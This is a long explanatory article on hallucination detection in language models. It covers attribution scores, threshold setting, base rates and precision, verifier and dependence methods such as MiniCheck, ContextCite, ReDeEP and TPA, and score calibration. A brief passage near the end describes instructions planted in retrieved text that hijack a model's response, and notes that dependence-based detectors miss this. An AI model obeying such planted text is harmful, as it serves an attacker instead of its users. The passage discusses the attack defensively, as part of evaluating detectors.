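# Calibrating Attribution Scores and Setting Thresholds for Hallucination Detection in Language Models

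## What a hallucination flag is and how it can be wrong

A large language model can write a fluent sentence that nothing in its source material supports, which researchers call a hallucination. People can't check every output of a busy system against every source document, so developers build detectors that send suspicious sentences to a person or another program. One family of detectors uses attribution. These detectors split the output into claims (single statements short enough to check on their own), compare each claim with the evidence, and compute an attribution score for the strength of the link between them. A claim gets a flag if its score is at or below a set threshold.

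Most of these detectors are used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes an answer with citations.

### From a cited sentence to a flag

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that search scientific papers and write cited summaries. The audit found this unsupported sentence: "unsupervised fine-tuning may require further supervised or RL-based alignment for optimal performance" (RL is reinforcement learning). The cited passage compares fine-tuning with RAG and contains no claim about alignment.

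The sentence and passage go together into a verifier model, AttrScore-3B, which returns a support score *s* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the passage supports the sentence. The operator sets a threshold τ beforehand, and Goo and colleagues' program flags the sentence if *s* ≤ τ. If τ is 0.3, a score of 0.1 triggers a flag and a score of 0.6 does not. Before flagging a sentence, the program looks for another retrieved passage that supports it and, if it finds one, moves the citation there. In this case it found none, so it marked the citation as unverified and left the sentence in place for a human to read.

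The scores of good and bad citations overlap. On human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, the mean score was 0.54 where the passage supported the claim and 0.20 where it did not, and a sentence scoring 0.35 could belong to either group. Wherever the operator sets the threshold τ, some bad citations will score above it and some good ones below.

### Support and truth

A hallucination flag is about whether the evidence supports a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of support as being "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), and much later work builds on its definition. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, interpreting *s* relative to the time it was written.

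The sentence must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" does not, so someone has to use the conversation to rewrite it as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." A passage that gives Harrison's birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) then supports the sentence, even though it doesn't state his age. Support can rest on simple inference but not on outside knowledge, and the whole statement fails if a single detail is altered.

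A true claim can therefore be unsupported. For a question about which musical contains "You'll Never Walk Alone", one reference answer in Rashkin and colleagues' data names the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is correct, but the evidence passage, about Liverpool Football Club, mentions the musical without giving its year, and the raters marked the answer as not attributable.

A false claim can also have full support when the source is wrong. If a web page wrongly gives July 2006 as the release date of "Wonderwall Music", a sentence that repeats the date passes the test, because it is true according to the page. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other measures. In practice, the source is often wrong because it is old. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked a model's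 answers about heart disease against European Society of Cardiology guidelines and audited all 606 flags by hand. In 37 of these, the claim followed a different edition of the guideline from the one on file. A verifier given that other edition would presumably not have flagged those claims.

Goo and colleagues ran their verifier on PubMedQA, where the label is whether a study's conclusion is yes or no, and found almost no agreement with the labels beyond chance (Cohen's κ of 0.02 on 843 items). The verifier is more likely to be measuring something other than correctness than to be useless, because it separates supported from unsupported claims well on other data.

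Definitions of hallucination vary. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, define it as any nonfactual content and flag a whole response when its confidence score falls below the threshold, without checking source documents. Under their definition, a perfect detector would not flag the *Carousel* answer, because it is factual, but a perfect support detector would, because the source does not support it.

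The gold label, a human judgment of support, is a little uncertain. Rashkin and colleagues had five trained raters judge each example, and pairs of raters agreed on support in 88 to 92% of cases across four data sets. The raters agreed with the consensus of two experts in 78 to 86% of cases on the two data sets where Rashkin and colleagues compared them. Many of the disputes were about names, such as whether the "Mayer" in the passage was the John Mayer in the answer.

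### Two meanings of attribution

So far, attribution has meant that a source supports a claim. It can also mean that the source caused the model to write the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind corroborative and the second contributive. Both fit one scheme, in which a function scores each pair of output span and source, and a cutoff determines which pairs count as attributions.

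Corroborative attribution compares two texts, so the same sources would support a sentence regardless of which model wrote it. Contributive attribution depends on whether a particular model would have written something else without the source. Worledge and colleagues apply this idea to training data. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Under one of their definitions, a training document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the causal question to passages in the model's context and scores each by its importance to the response.

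When a model misreads a passage, nothing in the context supports the resulting sentence. A corroborative method therefore finds no source for it, but a contributive method can point to the passage that the model misread.

A citation can also be correct even though the model didn't use the cited document to produce its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a model that recalls an answer from its training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named this post-rationalization and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model did not really rely on the cited document.

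Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and a tighter control. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, their baseline model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. Models cited the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set built from web pages. Without the planted words the rate is zero by design, because the test only uses passages that the model had not cited for that sentence.

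These rates, measured under tampering, show that a fair number of citations depend on matching words, but they do not measure how many ordinary citations point to a document the model never used. The 57% figure calls for even more caution because Wallat and colleagues did not subtract the citations that would have appeared without any planting.

A support score measures how well the cited passage corroborates a sentence, which is what someone needs to know when checking whether a reader can rely on that passage. A developer trying to find out why the model wrote a bad sentence needs a dependence score, which measures the causal effect of a passage on what the model wrote.

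### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 sentences, 50 of them unsupported, and a detector that flags 90% of the unsupported sentences and 10% of the supported ones.

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sentences that are unsupported, here 5%. The catch rate (also called recall) is the share of unsupported sentences that get a flag, 45 of 50, or 90%, and the miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-flag rate is the share of supported sentences that get a flag, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 45 of 140, or 32%. About two flags in three are therefore false, even though the detector is right on 90% of both supported and unsupported sentences.

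The cause is the base rate. There are nineteen supported sentences for every unsupported one, so a small slice of the large group outnumbers most of the small group. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-flag rate, *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

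The same detector would have a precision of 90% if half of the sentences were unsupported, and 8% if only 1% were. For half of its flags to be right at the original base rate of 5%, it would have to cut its false-flag rate from 10% to about 4.7% while still catching 90% of unsupported sentences. In the cardiology audit, Masimov and colleagues found that between 44.7% and 50.6% of a working system's flags marked genuine errors, depending on how the system retrieved its evidence.

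In the example, the detector flags 14% of the sentences, nearly three times as many as it should. A published "unsupported rate" taken directly from a verifier is also a flag rate, and it depends on which verifier is used. Goo and colleagues ran five verifiers on the same outputs and got rates from about 3% to about 18%. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search tool Reddit Answers, ran two verifiers on 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both.

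Verifiers differ partly in where their thresholds are set. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve compares them across all thresholds. It plots the catch rate against the false-flag rate as τ moves from below every score, where the detector flags nothing, to above every score, where it flags everything. The detector in the table is one point on its curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported claim scores lower than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

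A verifier's error rates depend on its threshold and on the kind of text it checks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, three of the verifiers that Goo and colleagues tested had almost the same AUC, between 0.87 and 0.90, but their error rates at their built-in thresholds differed widely. AttrScore-3B caught 54% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones, while DeBERTa-NLI, a stricter model, caught 97% and wrongly flagged 75%. On sentences that the literature systems wrote, DeBERTa-NLI flagged at most about 18%, so its false-flag rate there must have been far lower than 75% unless most of those sentences were unsupported.

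AUC does not account for the base rate, so it can make a detector of rare errors look better than it is. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the individual tokens (words or pieces of words) at which a hallucination begins, which make up about 2.4% of the tokens in one test set. A simple detector reached an AUC of 0.900 on that set, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against catch rate, was only 0.330. When errors are common, the precision-recall area can make a poor detector look good. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one method ranked a medical model's answers worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.37, but still had a precision-recall area of 0.73 because 76.5% of the answers were hallucinated.

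### What "5% error" leaves open

An operator who asks for an error tolerance of 5% could mean at least four different things, based on the table above.

| The 5% applies to | Most the example allows | What the detector does |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences without a flag | 2 of 50 | 5, too many |
| Supported sentences with a flag | 47 of 950 | 95, too many |
| Wrong flags among all flags | 7 of 140 | 95, too many |
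| Unsupported sentences among those accepted | 43 of 860 | 5, well within |

The last reading is the weakest. Even a detector that never flags anything would satisfy it, since exactly 5% of the sentences are bad to begin with.

Masimov and colleagues report a "miss rate" of 3.2%, which is the estimated share of accepted claims that a clinical expert would call wrong. But a single run of the same system found only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors that the audit confirmed. The true share may be even lower, because the count excludes errors that no run flagged.

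The measured error rate also depends on the unit being judged. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole outputs, so one bad phrase fails the entire answer. They did this partly because two sentences can each have support and still mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order. Counting by answer makes any system look worse than counting by claim. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, about 40% of ten-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim. Repeated flags also change the figures. In the cardiology audit, 284 of the 606 flags (47%) were right, but many flagged the same claim in different runs. When each distinct claim is counted once, 59 of 160 (37%) were right.

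Citations are a third unit. One of a sentence's two citations may fully support it while the other gives no support, so the claim is fine but one of the two citations is bad. Some claims have no usable citation, and evaluators have to decide whether to count them. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports one support rate for all claims and another for claims whose evidence an evaluator could open and assess. If 60 of 100 claims have such evidence and 54 of those are fully supported, the first rate is 54% and the second is 90%. A system could raise the second rate by not citing sources for its doubtful claims.

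The meaning of the 5% also depends on what it is averaged over. A rate that holds across all traffic may not hold in one part of it. In the Reddit audit, the stricter verifier marked 28.8% of all claims as unsupported, but 37.5% of those about finance. An average over answers also differs from an average over claims whenever long answers are worse than short ones. Goo and colleagues specify most of this in advance. Their tolerance α limits the share of truly unsupported citations that escape a flag, counted per citation, and they choose τ from labelled examples by a conformal method, which uses the ranks of past scores. The guarantee also averages over the possible draws of those labelled examples, so an operator with one unlucky set can miss more than α of the unsupported citations.

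## How attribution scores are computed and what they miss

A threshold can only separate claims by how their scores rank them. If a supported claim and an unsupported one have the same score, no threshold τ can flag one and accept the other, so many of a detector's errors come from the scoring method.

Attribution scores come from three main methods. The first uses a verifier to compare the claim with the evidence, which gives a support score. The other two give dependence scores. One deletes the evidence and measures how much less probable the claim becomes, and the other examines the attention weights and other internal values of the model that wrote the claim.

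### Comparing the claim with the evidence

The simplest verifiers are entailment models, which take a passage and a claim and return three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage implies the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. A detector can use the probability of implication as the support score *s*. A claim that the passage refutes can then get the same score as one that the passage never mentions.

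Trained fact-checking models take the same inputs but learn from examples closer to what language models write. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a summary of an interview about air travel. One sentence states that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, and that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The summary sentence contains four facts, and the interview does not support one of them, that experts disagree with the airlines about weather. To find this error, a verifier has to check all four facts and combine remarks by two speakers.

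Real errors of this kind are expensive to label in bulk, so Tang and colleagues generated synthetic ones. GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that imply it only when combined, and then it wrote a document containing the sentences for every fact. This document supports the claim, but a nearly identical version with one sentence removed usually does not. Another procedure deleted sentences from real documents. The two procedures produced 14,000 training examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment data set.

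The trained model is a function *M*(*D*, *c*) that gives document *D* and claim *c* a score from 0 to 1. When there are several documents, the claim takes the best score among them:

*s*(*c*) = max over *j* of *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

By default, a claim passes if its score is above 0.5. Most fact-checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to this threshold make little difference. An operator who needs a particular error rate may therefore have little room to adjust.

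On ten human-labelled data sets, the best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. The early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 75.3%, and AlignScore, an earlier fact-checker trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4%. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

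GPT-4 served here as a language-model judge, a general model that a program prompts to decide whether a passage supports a claim. A bare "yes" or "no" gives only two possible scores and no threshold to move. A program can get a finer score from the probabilities of the judge's next token. If *z*(yes) and *z*(no) are the model's raw scores for the two words (its logits), a simple formula is

*s* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

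With logits of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the support score is 0.73. With logits of 5 and 1, it is 0.98. The judge's most probable answer is "yes" in both cases, but a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the first claim.

All of these verifiers work from text alone, without access to the model that wrote the claim. One weakness is how they combine passages. Taking the maximum score across documents assumes that a single document supports the whole claim. The sentence about George Harrison's age when "Wonderwall Music" came out needs both his birth date and the album's release date. If the dates are in different documents, each document gets a low score, and so does the claim. Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents into one input, but their benchmark doesn't require evidence from widely separated places, so it can't show how well this works.

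Verifiers also score each sentence on its own, so a pronoun can leave the subject unclear. Tang and colleagues tried rewriting sentences to stand alone, but this did not raise the average accuracy of any of the eight checkers they tested. They suspect that the retrieved documents often made the subject clear anyway.

### Deleting the evidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, including a text that it did not write. A program can give the model a question, the retrieved passages and a finished answer, and record the probability of each token in the answer. It then repeats this without the passages. Earlier researchers used the difference to score whole summaries and answers. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applies it to single sentences. For a sentence *y* with |*y*| tokens and a context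 *c*, the log-likelihood gap is

gap(*y*) = (1/|*y*|) × Σₜ [log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *c*) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, no context)]

Suppose a sentence has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 when the passages are present and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05 when they are not. The differences in log-probability are 0, 1.39 and 2.30, and the gap is their mean, 1.23. The passages make a typical token about 3.4 times as probable. A sentence with a gap near zero would be about as probable without the passages, so the detector flags it. The method runs the model twice and needs no training, although choosing the threshold still requires labelled examples.

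The model that scores a sentence can be different from the one that wrote it. None of the six scorers in Bouke's tests had written the answers, so the method can check a hosted system whose weights are secret. But the gap then measures how much the scorer depends on the passages, which is weak evidence about why the original model wrote the sentence. The original model may have written it from memory even if a smaller scorer could not have predicted it without the passages.

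The gap also doesn't show which passage mattered. To find out, Bouke splits the context into five chunks, removes each chunk *s*ₖ in turn, and takes the largest fall:

drop(*y*) = max over *k* of (1/|*y*|) × Σₜ [log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *c*) − log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *c* without *s*ₖ)]

The chunk whose removal causes the largest drop becomes the candidate source shown to a reviewer, and human annotators usually agreed that it supported the sentence. This leave-one-out method takes seven passes (one with all the chunks, one with none and five with one chunk missing). The method adds little to detection. On RAGTruth, a set of RAG answers in which people marked the hallucinated text, the gap alone had an AUC of 0.745 and the leave-one-out drops about 0.71. Deleting a chunk also shortens the context and moves the later tokens, so part of any drop is unrelated to evidence.

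Leave-one-out becomes expensive when the sources are single sentences, because each one needs its own pass. It also can't show what happens when two sources disappear together. *ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, gets around both problems by deleting sources at random:

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list *v* of zeros and ones, one for each source, and delete the sources marked 0.
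3. Record *f*(*v*), the probability of the original response given what remains.
4. Repeat, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the response's probability from the list.

The linear model works with log-odds, because a probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1 and a straight line can:

log(*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

Each weight *w* is the attribution score of one source. LASSO, the fitting method, minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits attribution because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to find the two that the response depended on. Removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate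 effects, as a linear model assumes.

A high weight suggests that a statement depends on a source but doesn't establish that the source supports it. To check whether an answer was correct, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave the highest-scoring sources back to the model and asked whether the statement followed from them. On two question-answering datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving the model the entire context. Bouke instead used the weights directly, flagging a sentence if its largest positive weight was low.

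### Looking inside the model

Using attribution to judge a model's confidence is an older idea. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, list attribution-based confidence as one confidence measure for machine learning. That metric was for classifiers, and attribution meant the influence of input features, such as pixels, on the predicted class.

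Attention is the most accessible internal signal in a language model. To produce a token, the model mixes information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights set how much each token contributes. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads, and each head has its own attention weights.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, turn these weights into a score for summaries of doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports. For each generated token *t*, they average the weights over all layers and heads, add up the averages *a*ₜ within each source sentence *S*ⱼ, and keep the largest total:

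*c*ₜ = max over *j* of Σ *a*ₜ(*i*) for tokens *i* in *S*ⱼ

A high value means attention is concentrated on one source sentence. A generated sentence's groundedness score combines the values over that sentence, for instance by taking their mean. In one summary, the lowest-scoring sentence stated that the doctor had emphasised the need to investigate further, which the doctor never said.

The results depended heavily on the model. Groundedness had an AUC of 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, but 0.586 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even 0.586 is optimistic, because Yan and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each model, using the same data they report. With the mean, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, Qwen's AUC was only 0.518. They credit medical training for the difference, but the two models also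 come from different generations of the Qwen family, so this one comparison can't establish the cause.

Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. By Yan and colleagues' counts, this threshold caught about 43% of the unfaithful sentences and withheld about 6% of the faithful ones. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the sentences, and Yan and colleagues checked only 100 of them by hand.

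Attention weights show where information could have come from but not whether the model used it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures two things for each token.

The external context score estimates how much the current token depends on the passages. For one attention head, Sun and colleagues take the 10% of context tokens with the most attention and average their hidden states, the vectors that represent them in the model's last layer. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's hidden state.

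The parametric knowledge score estimates how much the token depends on what the model learned in training. Much of that knowledge seems to be in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden state into a next-token distribution just before and just after a feed-forward layer, then measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

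With *P* for the parametric knowledge score and *E* for the external context score, the hallucination score of a token is

*H* = *α* × Σ*P* − *β* × Σ*E*

The sums run over the late feed-forward layers and the copying heads (heads that carry tokens forward from the context) most closely linked to hallucination. Regression on labelled answers sets the positive coefficients *α* and *β*, where *α* is not an error tolerance. A high *H* suggests hallucination, the opposite of a high support score.

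In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. When Sun and colleagues disturbed the chosen heads and layers, the likelihood of truthful answers changed more than when they disturbed others. This shows that the chosen parts help to produce truthful text, but not that they cause hallucinations. The better of ReDeEP's two versions detected hallucinated answers on RAGTruth with AUCs of 0.746, 0.824 and 0.752 for three Llama models.

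Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, object that a contest between passages and stored knowledge leaves out most of the model. They divide the probability of each generated token among seven sources. At each stage of the computation, they convert the hidden state into a probability for the token that the model went on to produce. The contribution of a component is this probability after the component minus the probability before it. Suppose the probability is 0.02 at the start, 0.30 after an attention layer, 0.25 after a feed-forward layer and 0.60 after the final normalisation. The contributions are 0.02, 0.28, −0.05 and 0.35, and they add up to the final 0.60. The general formula is

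*P*(final) = Δ*P*(initial embedding) + Σ over layers [Δ*P*(attention) + Δ*P*(feed-forward)] + Δ*P*(final normalisation)

The attention part then splits four ways, according to how much attention goes to the question, the retrieved passages, the earlier tokens of the answer and the current token. With the initial embedding, the feed-forward layers and the final normalisation, this makes seven parts. Their total is exact, but the split within attention is approximate. Each head's share of its layer's contribution is proportional to the exponential of its effect on the token's logit, so even a head that lowers the logit gets a positive share.

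Heavy use of stored knowledge may signal a hallucination when the model produces a name, but it is normal for a word like "the". Lu and colleagues therefore average each of the seven contributions within each of 18 parts of speech and train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers. On RAGTruth answers from the same three Llama models, the classifier's AUCs were 0.787, 0.868 and 0.821, all higher than ReDeEP's.

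Their comparison on a second data set, Dolly, is unreliable. Almost all the values they list as AUCs for ReDeEP and seven other methods match the correlation coefficients in Sun and colleagues' results, and one is negative, which an AUC can't be. Using the AUCs that Sun and colleagues reported instead puts ReDeEP ahead of TPA on two of the three models (0.795 against 0.713, and 0.842 against 0.816).

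The meaning of TPA's features also changes between models. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama-2-7B but accuracy in Llama-2-13B, so a developer would have to retrain the classifier for each new model. Extracting the features took about 20 seconds per answer on a data-centre GPU.

The methods differ in the access they need:

| Method | What it uses | Access needed |
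|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, MiniCheck, AlignScore | Claim and passages | None to the model that wrote the claim |
| Language-model judge | Claim and passages | Token probabilities for the judge's reply |
| Gap, leave-one-out | Answer, with and without passages | Token probabilities for a given text, from any scorer |
| ContextCite | Answer, under random deletions | The same, from the original model if the scores are to explain its behaviour |
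| Attention, ReDeEP, TPA | Internal values | Weights of the model that wrote the answer |

### The methods on the same sentences

Most published AUCs for these methods come from different models, samples and units, so comparing them means little. The AUCs for ReDeEP and TPA, for example, are for whole answers. Bouke ran several of the methods on the same sentences and passages from RAGTruth, TofuEval (meeting summaries) and RAGBench (short answers to questions). The RAGTruth sample had 600 answers, half of which contained a hallucination. Each source document went entirely into either the development set or the test set, so no method was tested on a document used in development. The RAGTruth test set had 1,591 sentences, 213 of them hallucinated.

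| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Gap and other features, with a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

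The table shows AUCs for ranking sentences. For each verifier and for ContextCite, it gives the best variant that Bouke tried, which slightly inflates their scores. For MiniCheck on RAGTruth, the best variant took the full context as one input. The table omits ReDeEP and TPA because they need access to the internals of the models that generated the answers.

On RAGTruth, the judge and MiniCheck were clearly better than any dependence score. The usual argument for the gap is that it takes little compute, which is true compared with the judge. With a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, the gap took about 429 billion operations per sentence, one forty-seventh of the judge's 20,376 billion, and had an AUC of 0.717. But MiniCheck had an AUC of 0.831 and took only 717 billion operations. Someone who has a trained verifier that suits the text has little reason to use the gap. The gap makes more sense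 where no such verifier exists, although Bouke tested it only in English.

Adding the dependence features to the scores of the best verifiers, full-context MiniCheck and the judge, didn't help either. MiniCheck stayed at about 0.83. The features did raise the weaker entailment model from 0.721 to 0.793.

Every method did worse on RAGBench. The gap fell from 0.745 to 0.603, MiniCheck from 0.831 to 0.647 and the judge from 0.853 to 0.714. Bouke's explanation for the drop is that a model can often answer a short factual question from memory, so removing the passage changes little. Memory can't be the only cause, because MiniCheck doesn't measure dependence on the passage and fell even further. RAGBench also has the longest contexts, part of which didn't fit into the scorer's window in 23.4% of cases, and its sample is mostly biomedical. The question-and-answer format is probably not the cause,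 since the combined detector's highest AUC for any RAGTruth task was 0.800, on question answering.

### From tokens to sentences and answers

The gap, the attention score and TPA all combine numbers computed for each token, usually by taking the mean, which can hide a small error. Suppose the passages raise the log-probability of 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence by 1.0 each and lower that of one token, a wrong date, by 2.0. The gap is 0.85, compared with 1.0 if every token had gained 1.0. Averaging each part of speech separately is one way to keep such a token visible. On RAGTruth, this improved TPA's F1 score (a combination of precision and catch rate) over plain averages for every model, by 1.8 to 4.6%.

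The same problem occurs when a detector scores a whole answer. An answer counts as hallucinated if even one of its sentences is unsupported, and RAGTruth answers have about seven sentences each. Suppose one answer has six supported sentences with a gap of 1.2 each and one unsupported sentence with a gap of 0.1, so its mean gap is 1.04. Another answer has seven supported sentences with a gap of 0.9 each. Ranking by the mean makes the hallucinated answer look safer, but ranking by the lowest gap puts the two in the right order.

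In Bouke's test with the 14-billion-parameter scorer, scoring whole RAGTruth answers by their lowest sentence gap instead of their mean gap raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.814. On TofuEval, the same change raised it from 0.608 to 0.697. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance on RAGBench, and also for the smaller scorers on RAGTruth. Sentence scores were also better for finding hallucinated sentences. Giving every sentence the average gap of its answer lowered the sentence AUC on RAGTruth from 0.745 to 0.690.

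Scoring an answer by its lowest sentence score makes long answers more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances to contain a low score. If a threshold wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and these errors are independent, it flags 52% of fully supported seven-sentence answers. An operator who switches from sentence scores to the lowest score per answer therefore has to choose a new threshold.

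A sentence can contain several facts, so a detector can split it, score the support for each fact and accept the sentence only if every fact passes. Tang and colleagues found that splitting made no consistent difference to accuracy. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, AlignScore gained 1.1 and the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4, while the computation required rose two to four times. With splitting, though, a reviewer can see which part of the sentence failed.

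### Errors that come from the method itself

Some errors would remain even with perfect labels and a well-chosen threshold, because the score measures something other than support.

The gap can be small even for a well-supported sentence if the model already knew the fact. A log-probability can't be higher than zero, so if the sentence's tokens already have a typical probability of 0.8 without the passages, the gap can't exceed about 0.22, however clearly the passages support the sentence. A detector may then wrongly flag it. The year in the *Carousel* answer, which was correct but missing from the evidence, would probably also have a small gap, but flagging it would be right. Separating these two cases takes a verifier, which compares the claim with the text. ReDeEP may suffer less from this problem. Sun and colleagues found that when the model knew the right answer, its copying heads used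 the passages more accurately and its feed-forward layers added less stored knowledge than when it hallucinated.

**Duplicated support.** If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both leave-one-out drops are close to zero and a well-supported fact can look unsupported. The gap avoids this by deleting everything at once. ContextCite is partly affected. Suppose the log-odds of a response are *H* when at least one copy is present and *L* when both are gone. The log-odds are then *H* whenever the first copy is present, but average (*H* + *L*)/2 when it is deleted, because the second copy is present half of the time. Each copy's weight is the difference, (*H* − *L*)/2, which is half of what a single source would get. With three copies, each gets a quarter. The LASSO penalty reduces these weights further.

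Support for a sentence may be split, with one passage supporting the first half and another the second. Deleting either passage then affects only half of the tokens, so averaging over the sentence halves the drop. A verifier that scores passages separately also has trouble with such a sentence, because neither passage supports all of it. This may partly explain why MiniCheck's AUC on RAGTruth was 0.831 with the full context and 0.792 with one chunk at a time. Bouke recommends dividing the context along units of evidence, but did not measure how often duplicated or split support leads to a false flag.

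**Unsupported sentences on the right topic.** Passages about heart failure make related words more probable, including the names of drugs that the passages never mention. An unsupported sentence about one of those drugs can therefore have a large gap and go unflagged. On RAGTruth, contradictions were no harder to detect than unsupported additions, even though a sentence that misreads a passage shares most of its words with it. Bouke's combined detector had an AUC of 0.777 for sentences that contradicted the source and 0.770 for those that added something to it.

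A sentence that accurately repeats a wrong passage depends heavily on that passage and is fully supported by it, so its attribution score doesn't reveal the error. ReDeEP and TPA assume that the retrieved passages are correct. Deliberate attacks exploit the same weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in retrieved text that took over the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A person looking for an attack can use that ranking, but a detector that flags low dependence would miss the hijacked sentence. Catching it requires a separate check on the sources.

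## Turning a score into a probability

A support score usually lies between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the evidence supports the claim only if about 80 of every 100 claims with that score are supported. The way a verifier computes its scores does not guarantee this.

One cause is giving each claim its highest score across the retrieved passages, as the fact-checker in *R2VC* (2026) does. Suppose a passage that doesn't support the claim still scores 0.8 or more 5% of the time. An unsupported claim then has a 5% chance of reaching 0.8 with one passage, and a 40% chance with ten if their scores are independent. The fact-checker compares the highest score with a fixed cut-off of 0.60, but also uses it as an input to a separate calibration step.

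Training can also push scores towards the extremes. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a five-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Even after a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making the network more confident. Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this causes the overconfidence. Verifiers are also neural networks, so they could become overconfident in the same way.

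In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) ran an entailment model on 600 answers from small language models, and 74% of its scores fell between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not the answer was a hallucination. The labels mark wrong answers rather than unsupported ones, so the result only illustrates that a high score can be uninformative.

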